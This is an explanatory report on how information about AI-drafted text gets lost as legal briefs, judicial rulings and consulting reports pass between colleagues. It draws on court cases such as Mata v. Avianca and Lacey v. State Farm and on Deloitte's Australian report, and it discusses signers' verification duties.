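# Who knows that a draft was written by AI: provenance in delegated professional work

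## How AI-drafted work passes from one professional to another

The person who signs a professional document has often written little of it. A legal brief, an audit report or a consultant's slides may pass through five or six people first, and the signer is usually someone senior who read the document late and fairly quickly. Anyone along the way can easily use generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request, and the next person to handle the document may not know.

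A delegation chain is the series of people who handle a piece of work, from first draft to signature, and a hand-off is the point where one of them passes it to the next. Provenance is information about where a text came from, what happened to it and who did it. Every profession that delegates drafting is still working out who in the chain has this information when AI wrote the text, and how much of it a supervisor needs. Most of the evidence comes from law, because lawyers whose AI use goes wrong have to explain themselves to a judge.

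### Who does what in a legal team

In a large civil lawsuit in an American federal court, the first draft is usually written by an associate (a junior lawyer at the firm) or a contract lawyer hired for the job. If the client has engaged a second firm, its lawyers are co-counsel and may send sections or outlines. A supervising partner decides what to argue, edits the draft and deals with the client, who pays for the work but sees little of how it is produced. An out-of-state firm will often also need local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the court's district who files work drafted mainly by lawyers from elsewhere. The signer is the professional whose name is on the finished document and who answers for it. This may be the partner, local counsel or both.

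The opposing party and the court see only the filed document. If nobody on the filing side has checked it, the opposing party and the court must. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) cites several decisions in which courts say they are badly placed to do this.

Delegating work in this way is proper. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 decision that made AI's invented cases famous, Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that good lawyers "appropriately obtain assistance from junior lawyers, law students, contract lawyers" and databases, and Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. But the rules give the lawyers who file a "gatekeeping role". Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents.

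Almost everyone at the junior end of the chain now uses AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, law students working at a firm for the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. A partner who receives a junior's memo should probably assume that AI had some part in it, but that doesn't help much if the partner can't tell which part.

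### Why the next reader cannot tell

Research suggests that even an experienced lawyer may not recognize AI-written prose. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of whether people can tell AI content from human content. Of the 24 estimates for text, only two were clearly better than guessing. Readers were right 58 percent of the time on application statements and academic writing, which are about the closest material in the review to professional documents. In three of those studies, evaluators often thought the AI version was better. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found much the same for news, with 1,054 participants giving human and AI text scores that almost completely overlapped.

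Some people can recognize AI-written text. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which five people who regularly write with language models judged 300 nonfiction articles and, by majority vote, got one wrong. A warning may help too. In one study that Ramos covers, participants who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who hadn't been told. That study had only 21 participants, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the common experience that people look for something when they have reason to suspect it.

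AI-written text is probably even harder to recognize in legal drafting. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a report from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, notes that legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and repeats a lot of boilerplate, which gives detection software less to go on. A partner reviewing a draft presumably has the same difficulty. Nobody expects an associate's brief to sound like the associate, and once two or three lawyers have edited it, most of what was distinctive about the first draft is gone, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

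### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury. When the suit moved to federal court in Manhattan, his lawyer, Steven Schwartz, could not practise there, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague at his firm, entered the case and signed the filings. Schwartz kept doing the work. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. The firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases, and the service it used gave only limited access to federal cases. Schwartz tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

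LoDuca signed Schwartz's draft under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1, 2023. He later testified that he had been "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors. He did not look up any of the cases it cited. Castel found no evidence that LoDuca asked Schwartz anything about the research. The two had been colleagues for more than twenty-five years, and LoDuca assumed the work would be reliable.

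Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. In April the court ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. Schwartz again wrote the response, an affidavit attaching excerpts from an unnamed "online database", and LoDuca signed it. ChatGPT had generated the excerpts, and six of the decisions did not exist. Neither lawyer mentioned ChatGPT to the court until May 25. Judge Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000. He based his finding of bad faith on their evasions, and remarked that the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done in March or April.

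Schwartz knew where the citations came from, but LoDuca vouched for them without knowing. LoDuca said it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus.

Mata was the first famous case, but *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists a few from the weeks before it. In one, an appeal in Western Australia, a man without a lawyer had cited authorities that did not exist.

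### Hallucinated citations, and how many courts have found

A hallucinated citation is a reference produced by AI to a source that does not exist or does not say what the document claims. The wholly invented case gets most of the attention. Liu and colleagues went through real filings and found four other kinds of error:

- a genuine reference number attached to the wrong case name
- a page number that does not support the point
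- a quotation whose words appear nowhere in the decision
- a real decision cited for something it does not hold

The last of these is the hardest to catch. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that such a citation passes a database search, and a quick skim may even confirm that the case concerns a related area of law. Somebody has to read the opinion to see that it doesn't support the point. The same problem arose in Mata, where Avianca's lawyers complained that even the few cited cases they could find did not support the points they were cited for.

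Some models invent sources far more often than others. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT and looked up every case they cited. The early models got around 25 percent of their citations wrong, the best model of mid-2024 got 1.23 percent wrong, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57 percent wrong. Today's best models do better than any of these, at least on statutes. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2 percent of the sections they cited from memory, while GLM 5.3 Flash X Legal, a model with extra legal training, invented 11.1 percent. These figures exclude real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for.

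Charlotin keeps the usual count of court cases involving AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it stood at 2,334 on November 23, 2026, up from 1,455 in mid-May. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in a little over half of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mainly to better models and tools. The counts for recent quarters may still rise as more decisions come to light. Even so, the trend looks different from February, when the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, saw "no sign of abating".

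Charlotin's total counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where the use of AI remained unconfirmed. It omits fake citations that nobody noticed. Most of the cases, as Hicks notes, involve people representing themselves, who have no colleagues to pass work to. In February, the Fifth Circuit put the figure for American lawyers at 239. Stanford HAI found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California. Known failures are clearly a small fraction of AI use in court, but nobody can work out from these numbers what fraction of the failures is known.

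### Four questions in one

When a citation turns out to be false, people tend to ask whether anyone used AI. That runs together four questions, and a person in the chain can know the answer to one of them while having no idea about the rest:

1. Did a machine contribute at all?
2. Which passages did it write?
3. What did the user give it, and what did it return?
4. What has anyone checked since, and who did the checking?

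In Mata, Schwartz admitted in his affidavit of May 25 that he had used ChatGPT, but only to "supplement" his research. At the hearing two weeks later, he conceded that ChatGPT had been the research. Until then, the court had been told truthfully that AI had contributed to the argument but had been misled about how much.

The chat history Schwartz handed over showed that he had told ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit on a passenger's claim, rather than asking whether it does. He then asked for supporting cases, and then for more. A reviewer who had seen those prompts would have had good reason to look for legal authority on the other side, even if every case had been real.

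Castel records that Schwartz had confirmed two of the cases in the firm's database. Before the April affidavit, Schwartz had also searched for the full text of the main case, Varghese, without finding it. Knowing this would have helped LoDuca more than knowing that Schwartz had used ChatGPT.

Sometimes people can establish that a draft was poorly checked but not whether AI wrote it. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes State v. Smith, a Nebraska Supreme Court decision of December 4, 2026 about an appeal brief with two fictitious citations. The lawyer admitted not checking the citations enough, denied that generative AI had written the section containing them, and could not explain how they got there. The court made no finding about where they came from but referred the matter for discipline because lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

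Colleagues also learn less from the name of a tool than they used to. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions filings that came before a federal court in October 2026, whose author had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. "I got it from Westlaw" once implied that a lawyer had at least opened a real case, but now a colleague has to ask which part of Westlaw the lawyer used.

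### A brief with 30 citations

An invented example shows how the answers scatter. A brief with 30 citations is due on a Friday.

Co-counsel at another firm asks a chatbot to outline the argument and gets four pages with 18 citations. The structure looks sound. Co-counsel tidies the headings, reads none of the cases and emails the file to the associate with the message "outline attached".

The associate takes the outline for an experienced lawyer's research and builds a full draft around it, adding nine cases from a legal database after reading them all. The associate looks up the outline's 18 cases only to confirm that they exist, assuming that co-counsel has read them.

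On Thursday evening, the partner decides that one section of a careful associate's clean draft is thin, asks another chatbot for supporting citations, and pastes in three without opening them. The associate would normally look them up but thinks cite-checking is over. On Friday afternoon, local counsel receives a finished PDF, checks it against the court's page limit, signs it and files it.

Suppose two of the 30 citations are bad. One, from co-counsel's 18, is to a real case that does not support the sentence it is cited for, so the associate's search did not catch it. The other, from the partner's three, is to a case that does not exist.

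| Person | Knows | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Co-counsel | A chatbot wrote the outline; what the prompt was; that the 18 cases were unread on leaving | What the associate checked; the partner's additions |
| Associate | Nine cases are read; the other 18 exist | That a machine wrote the outline; the partner's additions |
| Partner | Three citations came from a chatbot, unopened | That a machine wrote the outline; that nobody read the 18 |
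| Local counsel | Who sent the PDF | Everything above |
| Client, opponent and court | Who signed | Everything above |

AI produced 21 of the brief's 30 citations, but the signer doesn't know that any of them came from AI. If the judge asked about AI, local counsel and the associate could both honestly answer "not to my knowledge", even though the associate did more work on the brief than anyone. The partner could honestly answer yes, but would be referring to only three of the citations.

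The risk of an invented citation also depends on which chatbots the two lawyers used. Only they know that, and local counsel can't tell from the PDF on Friday afternoon. If the rates in *NitiBench+* carried over to American case law and errors were independent, both of which are doubtful, 21 citations from one of the best models would include at least one invented source about 4 percent of the time. For the legally trained model in the same test, the figure would be about 92 percent.

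## How knowledge of AI use gets lost between colleagues

Correspondence released by the Australian government, letters from two federal judges and lawyers' sworn statements show how AI-written text passed from one person to the next and where in the chain people did not know that AI had written it.

All of these cases came to light because the text contained errors that an outsider could look up. They are good evidence of how colleagues fail to tell each other about AI use, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

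### From one firm to another: Lacey v. State Farm

Jackie Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm in federal court in California, represented by two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. The court appointed a retired magistrate judge, Michael Wilner, as special master to handle a dispute over which internal documents State Farm could keep confidential. In April 2025 Wilner asked both sides for short extra briefs, due at noon on Monday, April 14.

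Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George and the most senior lawyer on the team, had a trial due to start that same day. Short of time, he prepared an outline with help from three AI tools: CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI research tool and Google's Gemini. On April 9 he emailed it to Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, and Keian Vahedy, an associate there who was going to write the brief. The outline contained case citations but no information about where they came from.

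Vahedy had once worked at Ellis George and thought highly of its standards. He did more research on Westlaw and verified every case he found there, but he did not look up the cases in the outline. Keech sent high-level comments on the draft. On April 13 Copeland approved it and said that his firm would finalize and file it. Afterwards, all three described in sworn statements what they had known and what they had assumed:

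| Lawyer | Knew | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland (Ellis George) | That part of the outline came from AI | That whoever drafted the brief had checked its citations |
| Vahedy (K&L Gates) | That his own Westlaw cases were sound | That the outline's citations were "already cite checked" |
| Keech (K&L Gates) | That he had not verified the outline's citations | That Ellis George would run a cite check before filing |

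Each of these assumptions was natural for people who had worked together for years, but combined, they meant that nobody read the outline's citations.

In Lacey, Copeland signed the brief and was the only person in the chain who knew about the AI. He had sent out an outline and got back a near-final brief that had been through an associate and two rounds of comments, so he took it for checked work. He didn't know that K&L Gates had treated his outline as finished research, and the firm didn't know that it wasn't. Ellis George later told Wilner that Copeland had described his notes as "not intended to be a guide". That was a warning of a sort, but it wouldn't make an associate look up a case.

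Wilner found the authorities in the brief persuasive and looked them up. He could not find one of the cases, and a long quotation attributed to a real decision did not appear in it. At about four in the afternoon he emailed the lawyers about both problems. Copeland supplied replacements, and Vahedy confirmed that those two were accurate. At about six Vahedy sent in a corrected brief, with a covering email saying that the two references had been "inadvertently included". Nobody had checked the rest, and the new version still contained about half a dozen AI errors.

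The next day Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain, and asked whether anyone had used an AI product. Their statements arrived on April 18. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. In his ruling in May, Wilner accepted that the K&L Gates lawyers had not known about Copeland's use of AI, "nor did they ask him". He threw out the brief, refused Lacey the documents she wanted and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He criticized Copeland for the errors and also for sending other lawyers material without disclosing "its sketchy AI origins", which had put them "in harm's way".

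K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools until they had completed training on them, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access. Keech could therefore truthfully confirm that none of the firm's own work on the brief involved AI. But the block did not stop the firm's lawyers from receiving AI-generated text by email.

Nine days after sending the outline, Copeland himself could not say whether one of his tools had returned bad information or he had made mistakes copying it. He knew that AI had contributed to his notes, but not which tool had produced which citation.

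### From a supervisor to a subordinate: Johnson v. Dunn

Most worry about hidden AI use is about juniors. In Alabama, the person using ChatGPT was the boss.

The law firm Butler Snow was defending Jefferson Dunn, a former head of Alabama's prison system, against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. In May 2025 William Cranford, a lawyer at the firm, drafted two fairly routine motions and sent them to his supervisors, the partners Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), whose account is largely in the lawyers' own words, Reeves asked ChatGPT for cases to support two legal points, added its answers to the drafts without looking them up, and sent the drafts back. Cranford read the additions for typing and grammatical errors, then signed and filed the motions with five false citations in them.

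Cranford told the court that he does "not typically check citations that are added" by either supervisor. Lunsford, one of the two supervisors, also said that whoever adds an authority makes sure it is right. He explained that he and Reeves usually took such citations from the team's earlier briefs. Not rechecking citations from those briefs is a defensible way to save time, though the court was less sympathetic and observed that the team seemed to reuse old material without verifying it. But the custom relied on the belief that a partner's citations came from earlier briefs, and nobody else had any way of knowing that this was no longer true once Reeves had used ChatGPT.

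In most offices, senior staff also review junior staff's work, but a senior reviewer's additions go back to a junior whose job is to insert them. Cranford was the only person left who could have caught the bad citations, and he was treating them as instructions from his boss.

Cranford received the two sets of edits in different forms. Those for the motion about taking Johnson's deposition came in redline, with the changes marked on the page, and those for the motion to compel answers from Johnson came as plain text. With the redline, Cranford could see exactly which words Reeves had added, but the false citations still got through. One example of each is not much of a comparison, but it is easy to see why the marking made no difference. A redline shows that a passage came from Reeves, which gave Cranford a reason to leave it alone. He needed to know that the passage came from ChatGPT, and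 a redline does not record that.

Lunsford was supposed to be a second reviewer, but he did not read the deposition motion. He scanned the other motion on a Sunday night, looking mainly at the facts and the headings, and replied within about fifteen minutes. He said he would have read it more closely if he had been the only reviewer, but Reeves had already reviewed it.

Each motion carried four lawyers' names, but only Reeves knew that ChatGPT had been used. Two of the others had not worked on the motions. Daniel Chism had received the drafts by email but never reviewed them, and Cranford had put Lynette Potter's name on the motion to compel by mistake. A judge seeing four names might reasonably have thought that several people had vouched for the citations.

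Since June 2023, Butler Snow had required its lawyers to get written permission from their practice group leader before using AI tools for research, and to check the results in full. Lunsford, the group leader, told the court that he had never received a request and did not know of any of the firm's lawyers relying on AI for filings. But the lack of requests didn't show that nobody was using AI, since lawyers could have used it without asking. Reeves, Lunsford's deputy, admitted that he had known about the restriction and had not complied with it.

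Johnson's lawyers found the false citations and reported them to the Alabama court on May 15, suggesting that AI might be responsible. The court ran its own searches and demanded an explanation the next day. On May 19 the opposing lawyers admitted that Reeves had used ChatGPT. The court publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, though it accepted that Cranford and Lunsford had not known about the AI use. It took no action against the firm.

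Reeves said that this had not happened before, but Butler Snow could hardly take that on trust. Finding out after the fact, from the documents alone, whether someone has been relying on a chatbot takes a lot of work. Butler Snow checked the lawyers' other filings in Alabama's federal courts itself, then paid another firm to check them independently. Twenty-eight lawyers at the second firm went through more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no more fabricated ones.

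### From a contractor: Reddy v Saroya

None of the lawyers in Lacey or Johnson asked a colleague about AI before filing. In Alberta, a lawyer asked only after he had filed, and the answer he got was apparently untrue.

Christopher Souster, a Calgary lawyer, had hired a contract lawyer to write a factum, the written argument in a Canadian appeal. He told Mach (2025), in *ABCA says lawyer who banned firm from using AI tools responsible for...*, that the draft arrived on the morning it was due, at twice the permitted length and missing some key information. His firm spent hours fixing it and had little time left for the citations. He had banned generative AI at the firm the month before, partly because he didn't understand it well enough to write a policy that would protect his clients. He had not heard of AI hallucinations, and it did not occur to him that a case in the draft might be fake.

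Souster filed the factum on December 16, 2024. The opposing lawyer, Ivan Ioudine, could not find seven of the cases it cited. Six of them were supposedly decisions of the court hearing the appeal, according to Hamilton (2025) in *The Alberta Court of Appeal Weighs in on the use of AI*. Ioudine contacted Souster before filing his own argument. According to the Court of Appeal of Alberta in *Reddy v Saroya* (2026), Souster at one point suggested that typographical errors were to blame, and he showed no urgency even though Ioudine's factum was due within days.

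Souster also asked the contractor, who assured him that he had not used a language model. Souster later concluded that this might not be true. When the court ruled on costs in January 2026, it described the factum, without qualification, as the work of a contractor who had used a language model.

Souster probably should have asked earlier whether the contractor had used AI. On the day the draft arrived, the contractor had only a late delivery to apologize for. After Ioudine's message, saying yes would have meant admitting to seven fake cases. But a contractor willing to lie in December might also have lied if asked earlier, and Souster had no way to test the answer.

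Souster could have checked whether the cases existed. Alberta's rules require a factum to include a link to or a copy of every authority it cites. His factum had neither, and nearly half the cases in its list of authorities did not exist. The Court of Appeal of Alberta pointed out that following the rule would have exposed them immediately. This check works whatever a contractor says about his tools, because he cannot supply a working link to a decision that no court made.

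The court ordered Souster to pay $17,550 plus tax personally, partly because of his behavior after the warning, including putting forward the typographical errors theory without properly investigating. The other side had claimed $68,266. Souster told Mach that he would now put protective terms into his agreements with contract lawyers. Amy Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, wondered whether other lawyers would also want clauses on AI use. Such a clause should make some contractors more careful, and it gives the hiring lawyer a grievance against one who lies, though the hiring lawyer still has to discover the lie.

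### From staff to a judge

Judges delegate drafting too. In October 2025 two federal judges wrote to Robert Conrad, director of the courts' administrative office, to explain rulings they had issued and then withdrawn that summer. Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had asked both judges about AI.

Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, reported that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on a decision in a securities case. The intern had acted "without authorization, without disclosure", and against the rules of both the judge's chambers and the law school. Until then, Neals had told his staff about the chambers rule only in conversation. In Mississippi, a law clerk used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order. Wingate (2025), the judge, called the tool a "foundational drafting assistant" that had pulled together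 public information from the docket.

Both judges blamed the failure on skipped checks. In nearly identical sentences, they wrote that drafts in their chambers normally go through several levels of review, including cite checking, and that an early draft went onto the public docket without that review. This defense is plausible because a cite check would probably have caught invented authorities whoever had written the draft. But the judges were accounting for their own chambers, and neither letter includes a statement from the intern or the clerk. Wingate does not say whether he knew about Perplexity at the time or whether the clerk broke a rule by using it, so it is unclear from his letter whether anyone was kept unaware of the AI use.

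The people in the lawsuits learned less than Conrad did. Defense lawyers had spotted the errors in both rulings. Neals wrote in a footnote to his final opinion that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but did not mention ChatGPT. In an order on August 1, Wingate called the mistakes "clerical", by which he later said he meant a failure to check that some information was accurate. Lawyers who find errors in a ruling can only ask for an explanation, whereas a judge who finds fake cases in a brief can order the lawyers to explain them within days. In these cases, the fuller explanation came more than three months after the rulings, once a senator had asked for it.

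The two judges also responded somewhat differently. Neals put his ban on AI in writing and tightened his review process. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently and has every cited case printed from Westlaw and attached to the final version. A written ban depends on the next intern obeying it or admitting to breaking it. Printing the cases would expose an invented one even if the clerk never mentioned AI.

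### From a consultant to the client: Deloitte in Australia

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte for A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the department's system for enforcing conditions on welfare payments. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. The department had discussed the use of AI with Deloitte in some detail and had agreed to it.

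Deloitte (2025) told Australia's finance department in a letter on September 2 that its team had proposed using generative AI to analyze the computer code behind the system, and had written up the risks. The employment department assessed the proposal and consented to a ChatGPT-based tool running on its own cloud account. Shortly before delivering the report, the team used AI again for "publishing related tasks". It used ChatGPT and an in-house chatbot called MyAssist to shorten a summary of a court case, and set out to "complete and format" the citations with them.

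Using a language model to complete footnotes is riskier than using it to format them, which sounds too trivial to mention to a client. A model given a partial reference may well make up the missing part. Deloitte's published report cited two nonexistent books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and gave an invented title for an article by another academic, Terry Carney. Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the chatbot's output and corrected some errors but missed others.

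An academic noticed the errors, and on August 22 a journalist contacted the department. The correspondence that followed is public. It begins with *Urgent response requested* (Rishniw, 2025), an email in which the department's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day. Deloitte's staff apologized and mentioned poorly transcribed citations. In a September 2 letter, Deloitte told the finance department that Rishniw's department, the client, knew the "nature and cause of the errors". Rishniw replied that "at no point" had Deloitte told her department that the cause was AI. Her department seems to have learned this from the letter to the finance department. Rishniw added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

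Deloitte sent a corrected report on September 26. In the covering letter, it said that the methodology sections now recorded the use of generative AI, but the only entry it described was for the tool the department had approved for the technical work, not for the tools that had damaged the footnotes. Going by that letter, a reader who checked the methodology for AI use would learn only about the use that had caused no known problems.

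In Deloitte's formal apology in October, its Australian chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The firm refunded A$97,587, less than a quarter of its fee, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). None of the letters shows who ran the chatbots or whether the partner in charge knew before August, so only the last hand-off, from the firm to its client, is well documented.

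Other governments have since made similar complaints about Deloitte:

- In November 2025 Fortune (2025) reported potentially AI-generated errors in a 526-page health report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which had cost nearly $1.6 million. A local news outlet had found them.
- In September 2026 the mayor of Wellington, New Zealand, said that AI had written "large chunks" of a $435,000 report on the city council's staffing, as Cross (2026), in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*, relates. The errors included staff counted twice and $21.5 million in overstated expenses.
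- In October 2026 Western Australia asked for money back over an AI-aided report on universities with fake references and wrong sums, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*.

These cases are weaker evidence than the Australian federal case, where the firm confirmed what it had done. Fake references point strongly to a language model, but double-counted staff could be human error. If the mayor of Wellington is right, though, a year after the first scandal a client was still discovering AI use in a report it had paid for.

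### What the failures have in common, and where they differ

In every well-documented case, an outsider caught the errors. Wilner looked up Lacey's authorities himself, opposing lawyers did the same in the other court cases, and an academic recognized the false references in Deloitte's report. The signers and supervisors had more time with the documents and more to lose, but they relied on a colleague's word, or at least a colleague's reputation, which an opposing lawyer has no reason to trust.

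In most of the cases, someone then gave an explanation that left AI out. They described the citations as "inadvertently included", typographical errors, a clerical matter or poorly transcribed. Some of these explanations look evasive. Others came from people who didn't know AI had been used, which caused further harm because they misjudged what had gone wrong. Keech wrote that when Wilner first raised the two bad citations, he thought the trouble was limited to those two and most likely came from that morning's formatting and upload problems. That was a fair guess for a brief researched by hand. Had he known that a chatbot had contributed to the outline, the two errors would have given him reason to suspect every citation in the brief. Souster's explanation of typographical errors makes sense in the same way. A misprint can easily explain one wrong reference but is very unlikely to explain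 seven missing cases, though someone who has never considered AI may not think of another cause.

How quickly people disclosed the use of AI seems to have depended on who was asking. Courts can compel lawyers to answer, and they got answers fastest. Wilner had sworn statements about AI four days after the brief was filed. In Johnson, the admission came twelve days after the first motion. Deloitte put the cause in writing 60 days after delivering its report. Wingate's letter came 93 days after his order, and Neals's came 112 days after his opinion.

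Nearly all of these workplaces had rules about AI. K&L Gates and Butler Snow restricted it, and Souster and Neals banned it. Those rules governed who could use the tools, but did little to help a colleague who received AI text from someone who had broken the rules or whom the rules did not cover. A ban may even make matters worse if it leads people to assume that nothing they receive was written by AI. Deloitte also had a policy on telling clients about AI use, but its team did not follow it.

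The cases differ most in whether a simple question would have helped. Copeland described his AI use in full as soon as Wilner asked, and there is no reason to think he would have hidden it from Vahedy, so one line in an email might have saved that brief. Cranford would have had to ask his own supervisor whether the supervisor's citations were real, which is harder to ask a partner than an equal. The intern in New Jersey had broken two bans and had an obvious motive to keep quiet, and the contractor in Alberta apparently lied. A client who asked Deloitte whether the team was using AI could have received a truthful yes, with a reminder that the department had already approved it, and would have learned nothing about the footnotes.

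## Is the signer responsible for AI use nobody mentioned?

LoDuca, Cranford and Souster each signed a court document without knowing that AI had produced part of it, and courts penalized all three. Whether that is fair depends on what "responsible" means. It can mean answering for the document, which is taking the consequences if it is wrong, or being at fault, which is doing less than a careful person in the same position would have. A signer who reads every case in a brief and misses one subtle error answers for the error but is hardly at fault. LoDuca was at fault because he read none of the cases.

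American courts hold signers responsible for what they sign and judge their fault mostly by what they checked. Not knowing that a colleague used AI to produce the document has made little difference in the decisions so far.

### What signers and supervisors owe

Under Federal Rule 11, a lawyer who signs or files a court paper, or later argues from it, certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis in law, as far as the lawyer can tell after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Courts usually apply an objective test, asking what a competent lawyer would have done, so good faith is not a defense. Knowledge matters more in the Second Circuit, which includes New York. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas notes in its *Memorandum and Order* (2026) that judges there must find bad faith before imposing Rule 11 sanctions if they raise the problem unprompted and the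 lawyer can no longer correct the paper. This helps explain why Castel's finding of bad faith in Mata, a New York case, was so important.

The Supreme Court made the duty personal in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). A lower court had sanctioned a law firm over papers that one of its partners signed. The justices held that only the partner was liable, because a signature meant that the signer had applied their own judgment. Judge Kearney quotes the Court's remark that a signer cannot leave the job to "some trusted subordinate" in *Memorandum* (2026), a ruling from Philadelphia. Since Rule 11 changed in 1993, a firm normally shares liability with its lawyers, but the signer still has a personal duty.

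Supervisors also have duties under the professional conduct rules, which most states have adopted, with variations, from the American Bar Association's model rules. Under Model Rule 5.1, managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures in place to keep its lawyers within the rules, and direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers they oversee comply. Rule 5.3 imposes similar duties for paralegals and other staff. A supervisor is responsible for a colleague's misconduct only if the supervisor ordered it, knowingly approved it, or knew about it in time to limit the damage and failed to take reasonable action. So a supervisor who didn't know that a junior used a chatbot has a partial defense under the conduct rules that Rule 11 doesn't offer.

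In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI. It said that managers should set clear policies on AI use, and that supervisors should see that lawyers and staff are trained in what the tools can and cannot do. It also advised that how much to check depends on the tool and the task. The Texas ethics committee was stricter in Opinion 705 (February 2025), which advises lawyers to always verify what a generative AI tool gives them.

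England's High Court reached a similar position in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases of false citations together. The judges held that the duty to check covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research as well as those who do their own, just as it covers a lawyer relying on a trainee. They also wanted heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure everyone providing legal services understands these duties, and warned that in future cases the court would ask whether they had. Most English barristers are self-employed and only share chambers, so the court was asking for action from heads of chambers who often have no part in a colleague's case and sign nothing.

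### The argument that a signature is enough

Many judges seem to hold something close to this position:

1. Whoever signs must check every authority in the document, whoever or whatever supplied it.
2. A proper check catches the errors that AI introduces.
3. So the signer doesn't need to know whether anyone used AI.

Holding signers responsible regardless of what they knew has several advantages. It works even when the drafter lies about using AI. The Alberta contractor's denial would hardly have mattered if the signer had tried to open the cases. Nobody has to define "AI use", which is getting harder now that legal databases have chatbots built in. It also removes any advantage in not asking, whereas if penalties depended on what a supervisor knew, the safest course would be never to raise the subject.

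Kearney writes that the signer's certification applies "regardless of workflow, staffing model, or internal delegation". The Nebraska decision in State v. Smith rests on much the same idea.

### Can a signer rely on a trusted colleague?

Taken literally, the duty to check everything would require a great deal of work. If checking one citation properly takes ten minutes, a brief with 30 citations takes five hours. Five lawyers signing it would need 25 hours, most of it spent repeating one another's work, and few clients would pay for that. The committee that revised Rule 11 in 1983 seems to have recognized this problem. Its notes list reliance on another lawyer as one factor in whether a signer's inquiry was reasonable.

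Courts have left very little of that allowance in AI cases. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, Rudwin Ayala, of the national firm Morgan & Morgan, drafted pretrial motions and asked the firm's in-house AI platform to add case law. Eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. The motions carried the electronic signatures of Ayala, his supervisor Michael Morgan, and local counsel Taly Goody. Morgan had suggested one of the requests, and Goody had contributed nothing. According to *Office of Bar Counsel*, an account of the case for lawyers, neither had received a copy before filing or knew that AI had been used.

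Morgan and Goody had some reason to trust Ayala's experience. His other filings in the case all appeared to cite real decisions, and he told the court that he had never used AI in this way before. In its *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming called Morgan's reliance "understandable" but still fined him and Goody $1,000 each. It fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge held that making no inquiry at all is never reasonable, however experienced the colleague, but said that some inquiry might have made it "a closer call".

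It isn't clear how much checking would have been enough. In the case before Kearney, New York lawyer Yen-Yi Anderson had asked a newly graduated law clerk at her firm to double-check every citation in a motion, and the clerk assured her it was done. Anderson argued that this was reasonable and that the clerk had used AI "unbeknownst to the firm". Kearney rejected both arguments and fined her $4,000, which she had to pay herself. He also mentions a California case, N.Z. v. Fenix, in which a lawyer hid her use of ChatGPT from the firm that signed. That firm normally checked other firms' contributions but skipped the check because of the lawyers' long relationship. The judge fined the lawyer who had used ChatGPT $3,000 and her co-counsel $10,000.

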